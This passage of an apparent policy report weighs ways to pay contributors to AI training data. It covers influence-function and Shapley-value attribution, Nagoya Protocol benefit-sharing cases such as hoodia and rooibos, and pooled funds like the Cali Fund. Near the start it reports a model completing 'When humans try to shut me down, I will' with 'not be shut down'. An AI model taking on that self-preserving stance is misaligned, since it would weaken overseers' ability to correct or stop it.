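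Correlations are far lower for more realistic training runs. Dagli and colleagues trained four language models from scratch, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters on 18.2 billion tokens, and compared each method's estimates with the effects of training on different subsets of the data. Their own method, STRIDE, did best. It learns small adjustments that imitate how training on each subset would change the model's answers, then uses them to estimate the influence of individual documents. For the largest model, its correlation was 0.17 after about ten hours on one GPU. LoGRA, an influence-function method, reached 0.11 and would have taken an estimated 52 hours. A simple measure of shared vocabulary reached 0.09.

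Individual attributions can also look odd. Dagli and colleagues gave a model the unfinished sentence "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and the model continued with "not be shut down". STRIDE traced this continuation to guidance for federal contractors during a US government shutdown. That document may have contributed, but its author would be surprised to receive a royalty for it, and an error in the attribution would be hard to prove.

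In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions pick out the right text. They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. For cases that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest. Up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences were correct for one construction, but never more than 35 per cent for facts. With the most consistent method, 66 per cent of the top sentences for facts in the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly partly because they were so short. The researchers warn that such errors could lead to "unfair compensation". Their largest model was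 trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, so the figures could be different for a commercial one.

Attribution also gets worse when many people have written the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model with 4 billion parameters a set of invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. Two changes to the formula together raised the success rate of six other methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. One counts only the few words in a document that matter most, and the other stops the method from ignoring words that the model already predicts with confidence. The main set of attribution runs took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

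Methods may well keep improving at this rate, but Yu and colleagues advise caution in using them to assign credit. For now, the estimates are least reliable for common knowledge, to which the most contributors would have a claim.

### When every share is close to zero

The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that better measurement alone would not solve the problem, because the marginal contribution of any one work to a corpus of a trillion tokens is "approximately zero". Music societies can pay by use because they have data on what gets played, but nobody can reliably tell which books or articles most influenced a model's answer. A society for AI training would therefore have to divide its money equally among everyone with a claim, including anyone who once wrote a social media post. Most of the payments would be too small to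 be worth sending, and Sag expects the money to end up with the large rightsholders who already have deals.

A single work's leave-one-out value is probably too small to measure, even if someone could afford to retrain the model without it. A novel of 100,000 words is less than one part in 100 million of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and leaving it out would probably change the model less than retraining on the same data in a different order.

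But works with marginal values near zero can still be worth a lot together. Similarly, one vote almost never decides an election, but all the votes combined do. In the simplest case, the small amounts add up, so 100 million works worth ten dollars each are worth a billion dollars in total. When works duplicate each other, their joint value is larger than the sum of their marginal values. A and B have leave-one-out values of 10 each, but if both left, the value would fall from 80 to 10, a loss of 70.

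Suppose a thousand people have each posted the same instructions for bleeding a radiator, and the model learned how to do it only from those posts. Each person has a leave-one-out value of zero, because the model could still answer the question without that person's post, even though it could not answer if all the posts were removed. The Shapley value would instead credit each person with a thousandth of the answer's value. Wang and colleagues make the same argument against leave-one-out scores, which could leave owners of near-identical data with no royalty however much the model depended on that data.

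Sag himself says training data is "valuable in aggregate", and he accepts that OpenAI could price the combined archive of a magazine group like Condé Nast. So the disagreement is mostly about whether scattered contributors can also pool their data and bargain as a group. Jia and colleagues propose that they form temporary "data unions" around particular training tasks. A marketplace would test combinations of datasets on small models, predict how much each combination would add to a full-sized model, and let the owners of a useful combination bargain together.

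Such a union could claim what no member could claim alone, as long as the developer had no substitute for its members' data. If 990 of the thousand radiator experts joined, the developer could train on the other ten and pay the union nothing. The model might also piece the answer together from related text. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the model trained on Wikipedia learned about 660 of the facts its data supported. The second model, trained without the sentences that supported these facts, still got more than half of the 660 right.

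The 990 contributors would still have 99 per cent of the Shapley value. They may deserve money that they have no power to demand. If so, they would need a law to get it, because a developer with free substitutes has no reason to sign a licence.

Groups are also much easier to measure than individuals. A developer could sort its data into 20 broad categories, such as news, fiction, code and forum posts, and estimate a Shapley value for each by training small models on the categories added in random orders. Each group could then divide its money by a simple measure, such as volume or readership. This measure would still misallocate some money, but only within a group, so an error among forum users would not change the novelists' share. Contributors would have reason to dispute how the groups are drawn. Under the usual Shapley formula, publishers who persuaded the developer to count newspapers,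 magazines and news agencies separately would tend to collect more than if they counted as one group.

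## What has the Nagoya Protocol paid, and what has it cost?

Under access and benefit-sharing (ABS), the provider and the user of a genetic resource agree on terms before the user takes it, so they need no formula for measuring a contributor's share. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, requires its member countries to support such deals. In 2026, governments published the first full accounts of what the deals had brought in, which was about $54 million, with nearly two-thirds going to India.

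### One transaction, step by step

Suppose a German skincare company wants to study a shrub that grows in Malaysia. The *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (CBD Secretariat), a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), is based on states' sovereign rights over their natural resources, so the company needs Malaysia's permission. The treaty covers research and development on the shrub's genetic or biochemical make-up. Importing the leaves only to sell them as tea would fall outside it, though national law can go further.

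The company applies to the national authority for prior informed consent. Malaysian officials can refuse on grounds listed in their law, such as food security or harm to the environment. If an Indigenous community has an established right over the shrub, or holds traditional knowledge about its uses, the government should make sure the community agrees too. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), 74 of the 142 members require prior informed consent in at least some cases, and 21 have decided not to.

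The two sides then write down their mutually agreed terms, including any payments. Park and Park (2024) point out in *Legal and economic perspectives on fair and equitable benefit sharing* that the treaty leaves each country to make its own rules for sharing the gains from patents.

Malaysia now issues a permit and posts it to the treaty's online clearing-house, where it becomes an internationally recognised certificate. The certificate has a unique identifier and shows who gave consent, who received it, which resource it covers and whether the use is commercial. Only 34 of the treaty's members have published any of these certificates.

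Malaysian officials can't inspect a laboratory in Hamburg, so the treaty makes Germany responsible for checking that companies there obtained foreign resources lawfully. Each member must name at least one checkpoint, such as a patent office or a research funder, to collect information from users. In the EU, users declare at the research stage, and again when a product is nearly finished, that they have followed the rules. Checking is the step that works worst in practice. Sixty-five members have a checkpoint, but only 33 received any information from users through it in the period the reports cover. German officials have fined users in two cases, but they had to drop others because the provider country never answered their questions.

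In return, the provider can receive money, such as an access fee, a payment when a product reaches a development milestone, or a royalty on sales. It can also receive training, equipment or a share in the research results.

### What countries received

Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, added up the figures in all 103 national reports that governments uploaded in the first half of 2026. Sixty-five of these countries had ABS laws, but only 22 of them reported receiving any money. Five countries received about 92 per cent of it.

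| Country | Received | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | About 8 |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | About 7 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | Nearly 8 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | About 7 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | About 25 |
| The other 17 | About $4.6 million together | Varies |

Covington advises the pharmaceutical, food and cosmetics companies that make these payments, so its totals need a second source. The CBD Secretariat, which had received 96 reports by 9 March 2026, counted about $53 million in receipts across 23 countries, including $34.6 million for India. The two counts are close, but both rely on the same government reports, which are inconsistent and incomplete. Some countries gave different amounts in two separate reports. South Korea does not disclose its receipts, to protect companies' trade secrets, and South Africa left out what companies pay directly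 to the people who harvest the plants. Brazil's figures cover 25 years, starting long before the Protocol existed. Forty-six members had not reported by March, though a country with large receipts would have had good reason to report them.

Taken at face value, the total is about $6.2 million a year worldwide. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books was worth nearly 28 times as much as everything ABS has brought in. The Protocol's receipts also look tiny beside the $200 billion a year in extra funding that governments think biodiversity needs, although one-to-one contracts were not designed to fill a gap that large.

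Receipts are low partly because most permits are for non-commercial research, which produces no profit to share, and because commercial products take years to develop. Costa Rica signed agreements with drug companies in the 1990s and got little from them, then turned to cosmetics and supplements, which reach the shops sooner. High rates can also put companies off. Peru asks for 15 per cent of net sales for the use of traditional knowledge, which users there considered too much. Twenty-two countries reported access fees or other upfront payments, while 12 reported milestone payments, licence fees or royalties, so many providers have charged for access to a resource without yet getting a share of what users made from it.

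Little is known about how the money was distributed within each country. India reported that payments had benefited more than 210 individuals and 10,414 local biodiversity committees. If all the money had gone to the committees, each would have received an average of about $3,300 over eight years. Bhutan's sums are much smaller but easier to trace. It received $35,539 for traditional knowledge and paid $29,096 of that directly to the community groups that had supplied the knowledge.

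Non-monetary benefits are more common. 59 countries reported some, usually research results, joint publications or training. Malawian scientists learned genomic analysis in partner laboratories abroad, and some partners paid for doctoral students' tuition and laptops. Ethiopia reported only $71,022 in monetary benefits, but said that a project on East African sandalwood had created over 130 permanent jobs and brought one village pumped water around the clock. The government was reporting on its own programme, but if these claims are roughly right, the dollar figure badly understates what Ethiopia gained.

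### What it costs to run

Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year complying with ABS laws, and that a few spend more than $10 million. A company may have to track samples through its laboratories and follow more than 100 national laws. On these figures, two companies spending $3 million each would together spend nearly as much as all the provider countries receive in a year.

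The estimate comes from the firm's own legal practice, and clients who hire a specialist probably have the most complicated problems. Van Vooren also represents industry on the steering committee of the Cali Fund, a newer pooled fund for genetic data, and argues that such a fund could cost less and raise more. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the high end of the range. If only 30 companies in the world spent $300,000 a year each, the total would be $9 million, still more than the providers received. Companies would still have to spend some of this money under any law that required them to know where their materials came from.

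Governments have costs too. Between 2020 and May 2025, Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration and related expenses, or about 16 per cent of the $2.0 million the country reported receiving over 25 years. That percentage understates the costs, because it covers only five years of spending and leaves out the officials who review permits and enforce the law. British officials had too many research projects to check by hand, so they built a program to pick out those the rules might cover and ran it on 62,973 projects. Worldwide, 54 members reported training 342,307 people in ABS, or about one trainee for every $155 received. Three-quarters of the trainees were in India.

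Non-commercial researchers lose time to the Protocol. They have told governments that the rules for research access are neither simple nor consistent, and users more broadly report slow or unclear replies from the authorities and out-of-date information in the clearing-house. These are complaints, not measurements of delay, but governments have taken them seriously enough to act. Costa Rica, for example, is considering a bill that would require consent only for commercial projects. *Friends with benefits* (2026), which examines successful ABS agreements, finds that users have obtained relatively few genetic resources under the Protocol since 2014, including in comparison with systems that pool resources from many countries. It attributes this partly to uncertainty about what counts as a benefit, which leaves both sides with more to negotiate.

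In *The Nagoya Protocol and the Legal Structure of Global Biogenomic Research*, Rourke, Halabi and colleagues trace this paperwork to a long history in which scientists from Europe and North America took samples from poorer countries and shared little of what they learned. Provider countries didn't like the results of the simpler system that existed before the treaty.

### Hoodia: a contract without a product

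The San, who live mainly in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, have long known that a succulent called hoodia suppresses hunger and thirst. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African research institute, patented these properties, and the British company Phytopharm licensed them. Pfizer then hoped to turn hoodia into a billion-dollar slimming drug.

In February 2002, after a controversy and some legal negotiation, the CSIR acknowledged that the San's knowledge had contributed to the discovery. *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes the agreement that followed in March 2003. The San would receive 8 per cent of the milestone payments and 6 per cent of the royalties that the CSIR received from its licensee. If the CSIR's royalty had been 5 per cent of sales, the San would have received 30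 cents from every $100 of hoodia products sold.

SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San* reported at the time that the San could expect between 8 and 12 million rand in milestone payments over four years. The first payment was 259,000 rand (about $35,000 then). According to GRAIN, a nonprofit that supports small farmers, San representatives regarded the knowledge as collective and agreed to share the money among all the San of southern Africa. There are about 111,000 San, so the first payment came to a little over two rand each, and it made more sense to put the money in a trust than to divide it.

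Pfizer gave up on hoodia within months of the signing. Unilever took over, and growers planted about 300 hectares, but Unilever also returned its licence and no product reached the market. A CBD case study describes a parallel trade in raw hoodia that had sprung up in the meantime. The San's percentages applied only to what the CSIR earned from its licensee, so that contract gave them no share of this trade.

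There were no royalties to divide, so higher percentages would not have helped. A second agreement, which the San signed in 2008, covers a product that is on sale. Zembrin is an extract of the sceletium plant that people take for stress and anxiety. The maker pays 5 per cent of sales of the extract into a San trust, plus 1 per cent for using a San logo. The San share the proceeds equally with two communities in Namaqualand that had given the developer a major lead.

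### Rooibos: twelve years to the first payment

Rooibos is a shrub from South Africa's Cederberg mountains that people around the world drink as tea. In September 2010 the South African San Council wrote to the environment minister to complain that the industry was using traditional knowledge without sharing the benefits. Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues (2019) describe what followed in unusual detail in *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement*. They include the San's lawyer and leaders of the communities involved, so this is the winning side's account.

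The industry had two serious objections. Companies had been selling rooibos for about 150 years, and the 1992 Convention doesn't apply retroactively. They were also selling tea rather than researching genes. The San and the Khoi, another Indigenous people who joined the claim in 2012, won the argument because South Africa's Biodiversity Act is broader than the treaty. It covers commercial use of a native plant that draws on Indigenous knowledge, even if no one has altered the plant, and the industry was still selling rooibos.

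Winning the argument took years. In 2012 the industry saw no reason to negotiate. In 2014 a government-commissioned study supported the claim, and the industry responded by planning its own study. The talks stalled in 2017 and needed mediators. The parties signed an agreement on 25 March 2019.

Rooibos processors now pay a levy of 1.5 per cent of the price they give farmers for the raw leaf. All rooibos passes through about ten processors, so the government can collect from them instead of from thousands of farmers and shops. The first payment came in July 2022, almost twelve years after the letter, as SowetanLIVE's *San, Khoi-Khoi communities get R12m from rooibos tea industry* (2022) reported. The South African government transferred 6,138,961.25 rand to each of two trusts, one for the San and one for the Khoi. The levy now brings in about $700,000 a year, which is probably a good part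 of the receipts that South Africa reports.

The councils receive the whole levy because others bear the costs. The San's lawyer did most of the work unpaid, the Khoi relied on Natural Justice, an environmental rights group, and the environment ministry agreed to pay for administering the levy.

The deal's main critics are Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives (2025), who have worked with small-scale rooibos growers for decades and set out their criticism in *SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough*. Many of these growers descend from San, Khoi, former slaves and European settlers. They entered the agreement only through the Khoi council. Some don't accept the council's authority, and some don't think of themselves as Khoi or San. The growers receive 5 per cent of the benefits, or about $35,000 a year between them, and are also expected to contribute to the levy. The white-dominated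 industry still grows about 93 per cent of the crop.

Schroeder and colleagues count the inclusion of these farming communities among the agreement's successes. Both accounts could be accurate, since the farmers did get a clause but it was worth little. A 1.5 per cent levy could never have redistributed the land. Who speaks for the farmers is a more awkward question, because the government had to recognise somebody as the holder of the knowledge before it could pay anyone.

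### Recognition and a say

Defenders of the Protocol can fairly say that money was never its only purpose. Even Van Vooren and Gevrenova describe it as part of a cultural shift towards treating genetic resources as national heritage. In 2012 an industry representative called the San's case "vague". Seven years later the industry signed a document that acknowledged the San and the Khoi as the holders of the knowledge and promised to explore jobs and bursaries for them. The San, who had one or two paid staff and a volunteer council, gained this because the law gave them a claim that the industry couldn't ignore forever. A charitable donation of the same size would not have brought them this recognition.

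Most Indigenous communities have not yet seen anything similar. Sixty-nine members told the Secretariat that they have Indigenous peoples or local communities. Of these, 56 have taken measures to ensure consent for the use of traditional knowledge, but only ten reported receiving any money for it. Many governments have not put their consent rules into practice, citing a lack of money, difficulty in identifying who holds the knowledge, and communities' distrust after past conflicts and misappropriation.

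When governments met in Nairobi in August 2026 to review the Protocol, the *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) welcomed the review but expressed concern at only "moderate progress" on traditional knowledge, and asked for more training. It also proposed an amendment under which Indigenous peoples would participate fully when governments write their access procedures. In other words, the Forum wants governments to carry out the Protocol properly, with Indigenous peoples taking part. One statement from a negotiating caucus can't represent every community, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that low receipts make the whole system a failure.

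### Would it work for training data?

A permit can follow a plant sample because someone has to hand the sample over. A developer could keep a similar record of where each document in its training data came from, and a regulator could ask to see it before the model's release. Listing the documents would be much easier than tracing their influence on the model's answers. But the rooibos and hoodia payments depended on a product whose sales everyone could see and connect to one plant. A chatbot draws on so many sources that its sales can't be connected to any one of them.

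Data also moves more easily than plants. A botanist usually has to enter Malaysia, or find someone there to send the shrub, which gives Malaysian officials a chance to ask for a permit. A developer can copy a Malaysian website from anywhere, and if one site's owner refuses, the same text may be on another site. Genetic research now has the same problem, because scientists can download a gene sequence without touching the plant. Of the 22 countries that reported receiving money, 14 have laws that also cover sequence data, though a law can't easily stop a download abroad.

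The number of providers is a bigger obstacle. The rooibos talks involved only two councils and an organised industry, yet they took nine years. If each permission cost a developer only $1,000 to negotiate, negotiating with ten thousand publishers would cost $10 million, which a large developer could afford. Negotiating with ten million individual writers would cost $10 billion before any of them were paid. ABS-style contracts could work for a newspaper archive or for Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings, but they can't cover most people who post online.

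States solve this problem for plants, since a company can deal with one government instead of every farmer. No government has a comparable claim to its citizens' novels or forum posts. A Wikipedia article may have editors in twenty countries, so it is unclear which country would be the provider. If governments claimed the right to license their citizens' writing, developers would have far fewer parties to deal with, but writers could no longer refuse to have their work used for training.

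The United States would also be a difficulty, because many of the largest AI developers are American. It has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, and according to *Ethical, legal, and social issues in the Earth BioGenome Project*, American researchers come under ABS rules when they work in member countries or use samples from them. If it also stayed out of a treaty on training data, American developers could copy foreign websites from home without passing a checkpoint.

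The two rooibos arguments differ on past use. Obligations under the treaty depend on when material was accessed, and several countries exempt material that collectors obtained before the Convention came into force. Costa Rica requires no consent for collections that date from before April 2007 and are of uncertain origin. A similar rule for AI would exempt most of the data that developers have already gathered, which is the main source of grievance.

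South Africa's law applies to continuing sales, so nobody had to establish who first picked rooibos leaves or whether they had permission. A government could likewise charge AI developers based on what they earn now, without proving what they copied in the past. Collecting the money would be fairly simple because there are only a few large developers, just as there are only about ten rooibos processors. Distributing it would be harder. The San already had a council that could write to a minister, but people who post restaurant reviews online have no similar body to represent them.

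## Have pooled funds for genetic data done better?

A permit under the Nagoya Protocol covers a physical sample, so it does little when a scientist needs only the sample's genetic data. In response, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) opened the Cali Fund, a pooled fund for genetic data, in February 2025. Users pay into the fund and a formula divides the money, so nobody has to trace a product back to a particular plant or microbe. Payment is voluntary, and by October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, less than the Protocol's deals bring in on an average day. Two older pools, for crop seeds and influenza viruses, require users to sign a contract before they receive the material, and the influenza pool has raised more than $200 million.

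### Why contracts fail for sequences

Digital sequence information (DSI) means genetic sequences and related data in databases, which people can use without the physical sample. Suppose a laboratory sequences the DNA of a soil bacterium from Kenya and uploads the sequence to a public database, as journals often require. Anyone can then download it, usually without giving a name. A company in another country can order a synthetic gene that matches the sequence, put the gene into yeast and sell the enzyme that the yeast produces. The company never handles the bacterium, so nothing prompts it to ask Kenya for a permit.

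Products also draw on many sequences at once. To design a better enzyme, researchers typically compare thousands of related genes, see which parts vary across species, and combine useful features from several. If those genes came from sixty countries, one-to-one deals would mean sixty negotiations, and few countries could show that their genes had mattered. The company could also drop any country that held out for a high price, because similar genes exist elsewhere.

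A developer that copies web pages to train a language model is in much the same position. Some developers also train models on genetic sequences. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, which learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA in much the way that a language model learns from text.

Genetic sequences differ from AI training data in that the people who upload them are mostly salaried scientists who want others to use them. A natural sequence also generally has no copyright, so provider countries have to rely on sovereignty over their natural resources, whereas a novelist can sue over copyright. Someone who posted on a forum in 2012 is in a position closer to Kenya's, because the text is public, the copies already exist, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the post could earn.

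Governments argued for years over whether ABS rules should cover sequences. According to Wageningen University & Research's *Digital sequence information (DSI) outcomes of the CBD meeting in October/November 2024*, they decided in Montreal in December 2022 to share the benefits from DSI through a multilateral approach with a global fund.

### What the Cali Fund asks for

The Cali Fund is named after the Colombian city where governments adopted its founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). Its money is expected to come from industries that use genetic data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN environmental negotiations, these industries include AI, while public databases and universities don't have to pay. Half of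 the money is for needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves.

Only larger companies are expected to pay into the Cali Fund. Its *2025 annual narrative progress report* (2026) sets out three thresholds, each measured as a three-year average: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A company that exceeds at least two of them should contribute 1 per cent of its profits or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with $30 million in assets, $10 million in sales and no profit exceeds only one, so it is not expected to contribute.

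The two rates produce the same payment when profit is 10% of revenue. A seed company with $1 billion in sales and $50 million in profit would pay $500,000 at the profit rate or $1 million at the revenue rate. A drug maker with the same sales but $250 million in profit would pay $2.5 million or $1 million. If companies can choose, those with profits above 10% of revenue will prefer the revenue rate, and those making a loss can choose the profit rate and pay nothing. Both rates apply to the whole business, even if little of it depends on genetic data.

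The fund also has nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay. One of the Convention on Biological Diversity's goals for the new system is to keep access to the data "open, free and efficient". A company that pays nothing can therefore download as much as one that pays millions, which leaves the fund relying on goodwill. There are good reasons for this rule, since medicine and conservation depend on open databases. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists posting the virus's sequence online, without waiting for a sample.

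### What it has collected

The first payment came on 19 November 2025, nine months after the launch, when the British start-up TierraViva AI gave $1,000. TierraViva's chief executive, Oldham, told Carbon Brief in *'Cali Fund' aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) that the payment was an "ice-breaker" for companies that were hesitating. His letter to the fund described TierraViva as a small company that was proud to be an early contributor. Oldham was not a typical user of genetic data, as he had taken part in the initial research for the fund, which Devex's *The problem with zombie funds* (2026) notes.

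The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists the $1,000, plus $7 in interest and minus a $10 administration fee. That left $997 at the end of December 2025, and nobody had received any money from the fund.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported a later total of US$7,085 during the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The money came from the British companies TierraViva and Prozomix and Belgium's E-BIOM, according to AFP figures relayed by EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). Two other businesses had pledged $3,571. None of the three contributors is a large drug, cosmetics or seed company.

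AFP also cited a preparatory document suggesting that the listed industries could provide $1 billion a year. That would require companies with combined sales of $1 trillion to pay the revenue rate in full. Makowska-Curran's *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* modelled the fund's potential using data on 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries. Split equally among them, $1 billion a year would be about $46,000 each. So neither low rates nor companies' inability to pay is the problem.

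A pool of this kind could be cheap to run. The trust fund office takes 1 per cent of each deposit, and organisations that carry out projects may add 7 per cent for overheads, so about $92 of every $100 could reach projects, before the cost of governing the fund. Its steering committee met twice in 2025 and planned two more meetings for 2026. Flying the committee to one meeting probably cost more than companies had paid in by then. Governments including Germany and Norway have helped to pay for setting up the fund.

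### Why companies hold back

Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet, told AFP that no country has a law encouraging contributions, and none is considering one. A company that pays takes on a cost its competitors can avoid. Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI cited these uneven incentives as a reason companies are reluctant to pay, but added that the early receipts can't show whether the fund will succeed.

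Companies also worry about paying twice. Several provider countries have their own laws on sequence data, so a company that had paid the Cali Fund could still face a claim under one of them. The fund issues certificates to contributors, and companies want national governments to accept these as proof that they have met their obligations. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends its money, according to Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India.

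Drug companies make a broader complaint. Guilherme Cintra of their international federation said that participation is low because of the fund's design, not a weak commitment to biodiversity. He also said that the fund overlaps with existing law and relies on wrong assumptions about how drug discovery uses the data. Devex's *Industry groups say Cali Fund for biodiversity 'not the right approach'* reported that other industry groups had already objected at the launch. The industry has an obvious interest in not paying, but a charge on total revenue is hard to defend to a company that earns most of its money from a drug with little connection to anyone's plants or microbes.

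That objection explains why a company wouldn't pay the full rate, but not why so few have paid anything. A company that thought a tenth of its business relied on genetic data could have paid a tenth of the amount. Lawyers might advise against that, because a partial payment could look like an admission that the rest is due. The simplest explanation is that a finance director has no reason to approve a voluntary payment that brings the company nothing in return.

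Exempting the public sector opens another gap. *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading*, from Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetic engineering, points out that public institutions also use DSI and license the resulting patents to industry. A company could benefit from genetic data this way without downloading any sequences. AI training has a similar gap, since a nonprofit can compile a dataset that companies then use.

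Governments disagree about the remedy. In June 2026, eight countries and the EU called for closer cooperation with business to unlock contributions (Carbon Pulse, *LCAW26*, 2026). In August, more than 70 developing countries asked for CBD members to review the fund's institutional documents, including an agreement between the UN bodies that run it (Ramakrishnan, *CBD*, Third World Network, 2026). Contributors want assurance about what they get for their money, while likely recipients want more control over the fund.

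### What the Yerevan conference did

The fund was one of the harder subjects at Yerevan. Company contributions were still under negotiation on 23 October, a week before the end, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments approved all the major texts on 31 October. The details below come from the conference president's draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, and governments may have changed some of the wording before adopting it.

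The draft reaffirms the rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, still as "indicative" figures. It notes a study of contribution rates and their effect on revenue and competitiveness, and passes it to another CBD body for discussion. It also asks for views on charging by product or service instead of by company, and on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, which governments had not agreed on when they set the rates. If there is money for it, a new working group would take up these questions and report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028.

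Contributors would get annual certificates as an interim measure, to encourage others to join. But the draft leaves the certificates' legal effect open, and each country is asked what it would have to change in its own law to recognise them. Until countries make those changes, a certificate proves that a company has paid but doesn't protect it against a second claim. Such protection was the companies' most practical request.

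The draft is most precise about how to divide the money. The steering committee could start making grants before governments agree on a permanent formula, provided that the fund reaches $150 million. With exactly that amount, the distribution key would work like this:

| Share | Amount | How it is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and economies in transition | $15 million | Equally among the countries |
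| | $7.5 million | More to countries with lower income per person |
| | $52.5 million | By an index of each country's importance for biodiversity |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities | $67.5 million | Among the same countries, by the same formula |
| | $7.5 million | For communities in developed countries |

Payments under the key don't depend on whose sequences a company used. This removes the measurement problem that makes individual royalties for AI training so difficult, but it also means a country could collect money without having supplied any useful data. If 140 countries qualified, each would get about $107,000 from the equal share, plus more if it were poor or had many species. If national law allows it, the draft would let communities receive money through their own institutions as well as through governments, which could spare them some of the delays that the San and Khoi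 had with rooibos.

At the rate of its first 20 months, the Cali Fund would take about 35,000 years to reach $150 million. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), the conference's closing press release, lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding and does not mention the fund.

### Two pools that use contracts

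The pools for seeds and influenza viruses predate the Cali Fund, and both control something physical that users want.

| Pool | What the user signs | When payment is due | What users have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cali Fund | Nothing | Never compulsory | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| Plant Treaty | A standard contract for each batch of seed | On sales of a product that others may not freely use for breeding | About $119,000 in the first payment, in 2018, and modest sums since |
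| Influenza framework | A contract with the WHO for virus samples | Every year, for companies that use the WHO's laboratory network | More than $200 million by the early 2020s |

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty), in force since 2004, covers 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize. Breeders sign the same contract to get seed from any participating gene bank, so nobody has to negotiate terms. Gene banks have sent out millions of samples this way.

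The contract requires payment only if the breeder sells a new variety that contains the material and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding, for example with a patent. The usual charge is then 0.77 per cent of sales. If others can breed from the new variety, payment is voluntary. Outside the United States, many breeders protect their varieties with plant breeders' rights, which generally allow others to breed from them, so most owe nothing.

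The first payment arrived in 2018, twelve years after governments adopted the contract. It came from Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, and if it was 0.77 per cent of sales, those sales were about $15 million. The Treaty's benefit-sharing fund has spent more than $25 million on projects for farmers, but governments gave most of that money.

New varieties take about a decade to develop, so some of the delay was unavoidable. That wouldn't explain a delay in the Cali Fund, which asks for a share of this year's profits without waiting for a product. The Treaty's larger weakness is that breeders can avoid the charge by leaving a variety open to other breeders, which is arguably a benefit in itself, or by working from a sequence without requesting the seed. The charge was therefore unlikely to raise much money even if every breeder obeyed the contract.

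**The influenza framework.** Laboratories in the WHO's global influenza network collect and study flu viruses and pass suitable ones to vaccine makers. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus after its government learned that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia might not have been able to afford that vaccine. H5N1 was killing people there, and scientists elsewhere needed the samples, which other countries could not easily replace.

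Governments settled the dispute in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Companies that use the network together pay the WHO $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010, with each company's share set by a formula. Most of the money goes to laboratories, disease monitoring and pandemic preparation in poorer countries. Patients whose nasal swabs supplied the viruses receive nothing directly.

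A vaccine maker that wants samples of potential pandemic viruses must also sign a contract with the WHO. It chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10 per cent of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, or reserving 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price. These promises could be worth far more than the annual payments, but they have not yet been tested in an influenza pandemic.

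The influenza framework has advantages that the Cali Fund lacks. A few dozen companies provide most of the money, and they need the network year after year because flu viruses keep changing. The total was fixed in advance, so the parties didn't have to argue about what each virus was worth. But the contract covers virus samples, not their sequences. If companies can increasingly make vaccines from a sequence alone, as Moderna did for Covid-19, they will have less reason to sign.

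**The Pandemic Agreement.** Negotiators are trying to close this gap with a new treaty covering all pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. Under the main text, participating manufacturers will aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

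In early 2026, governments were still divided over how to bind the companies that use sequence data. Many African and other developing countries wanted users to register and accept terms before downloading it. Some richer countries and drug companies preferred open access and warned that conditions would slow research. Registration would create a record of who had used the data, and without that record a country has little chance of enforcing the terms. But scientists would also have to register before getting data during an outbreak, and a company could still get the same sequence from a colleague or from a database that doesn't require registration.

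### What AI developers might pay for

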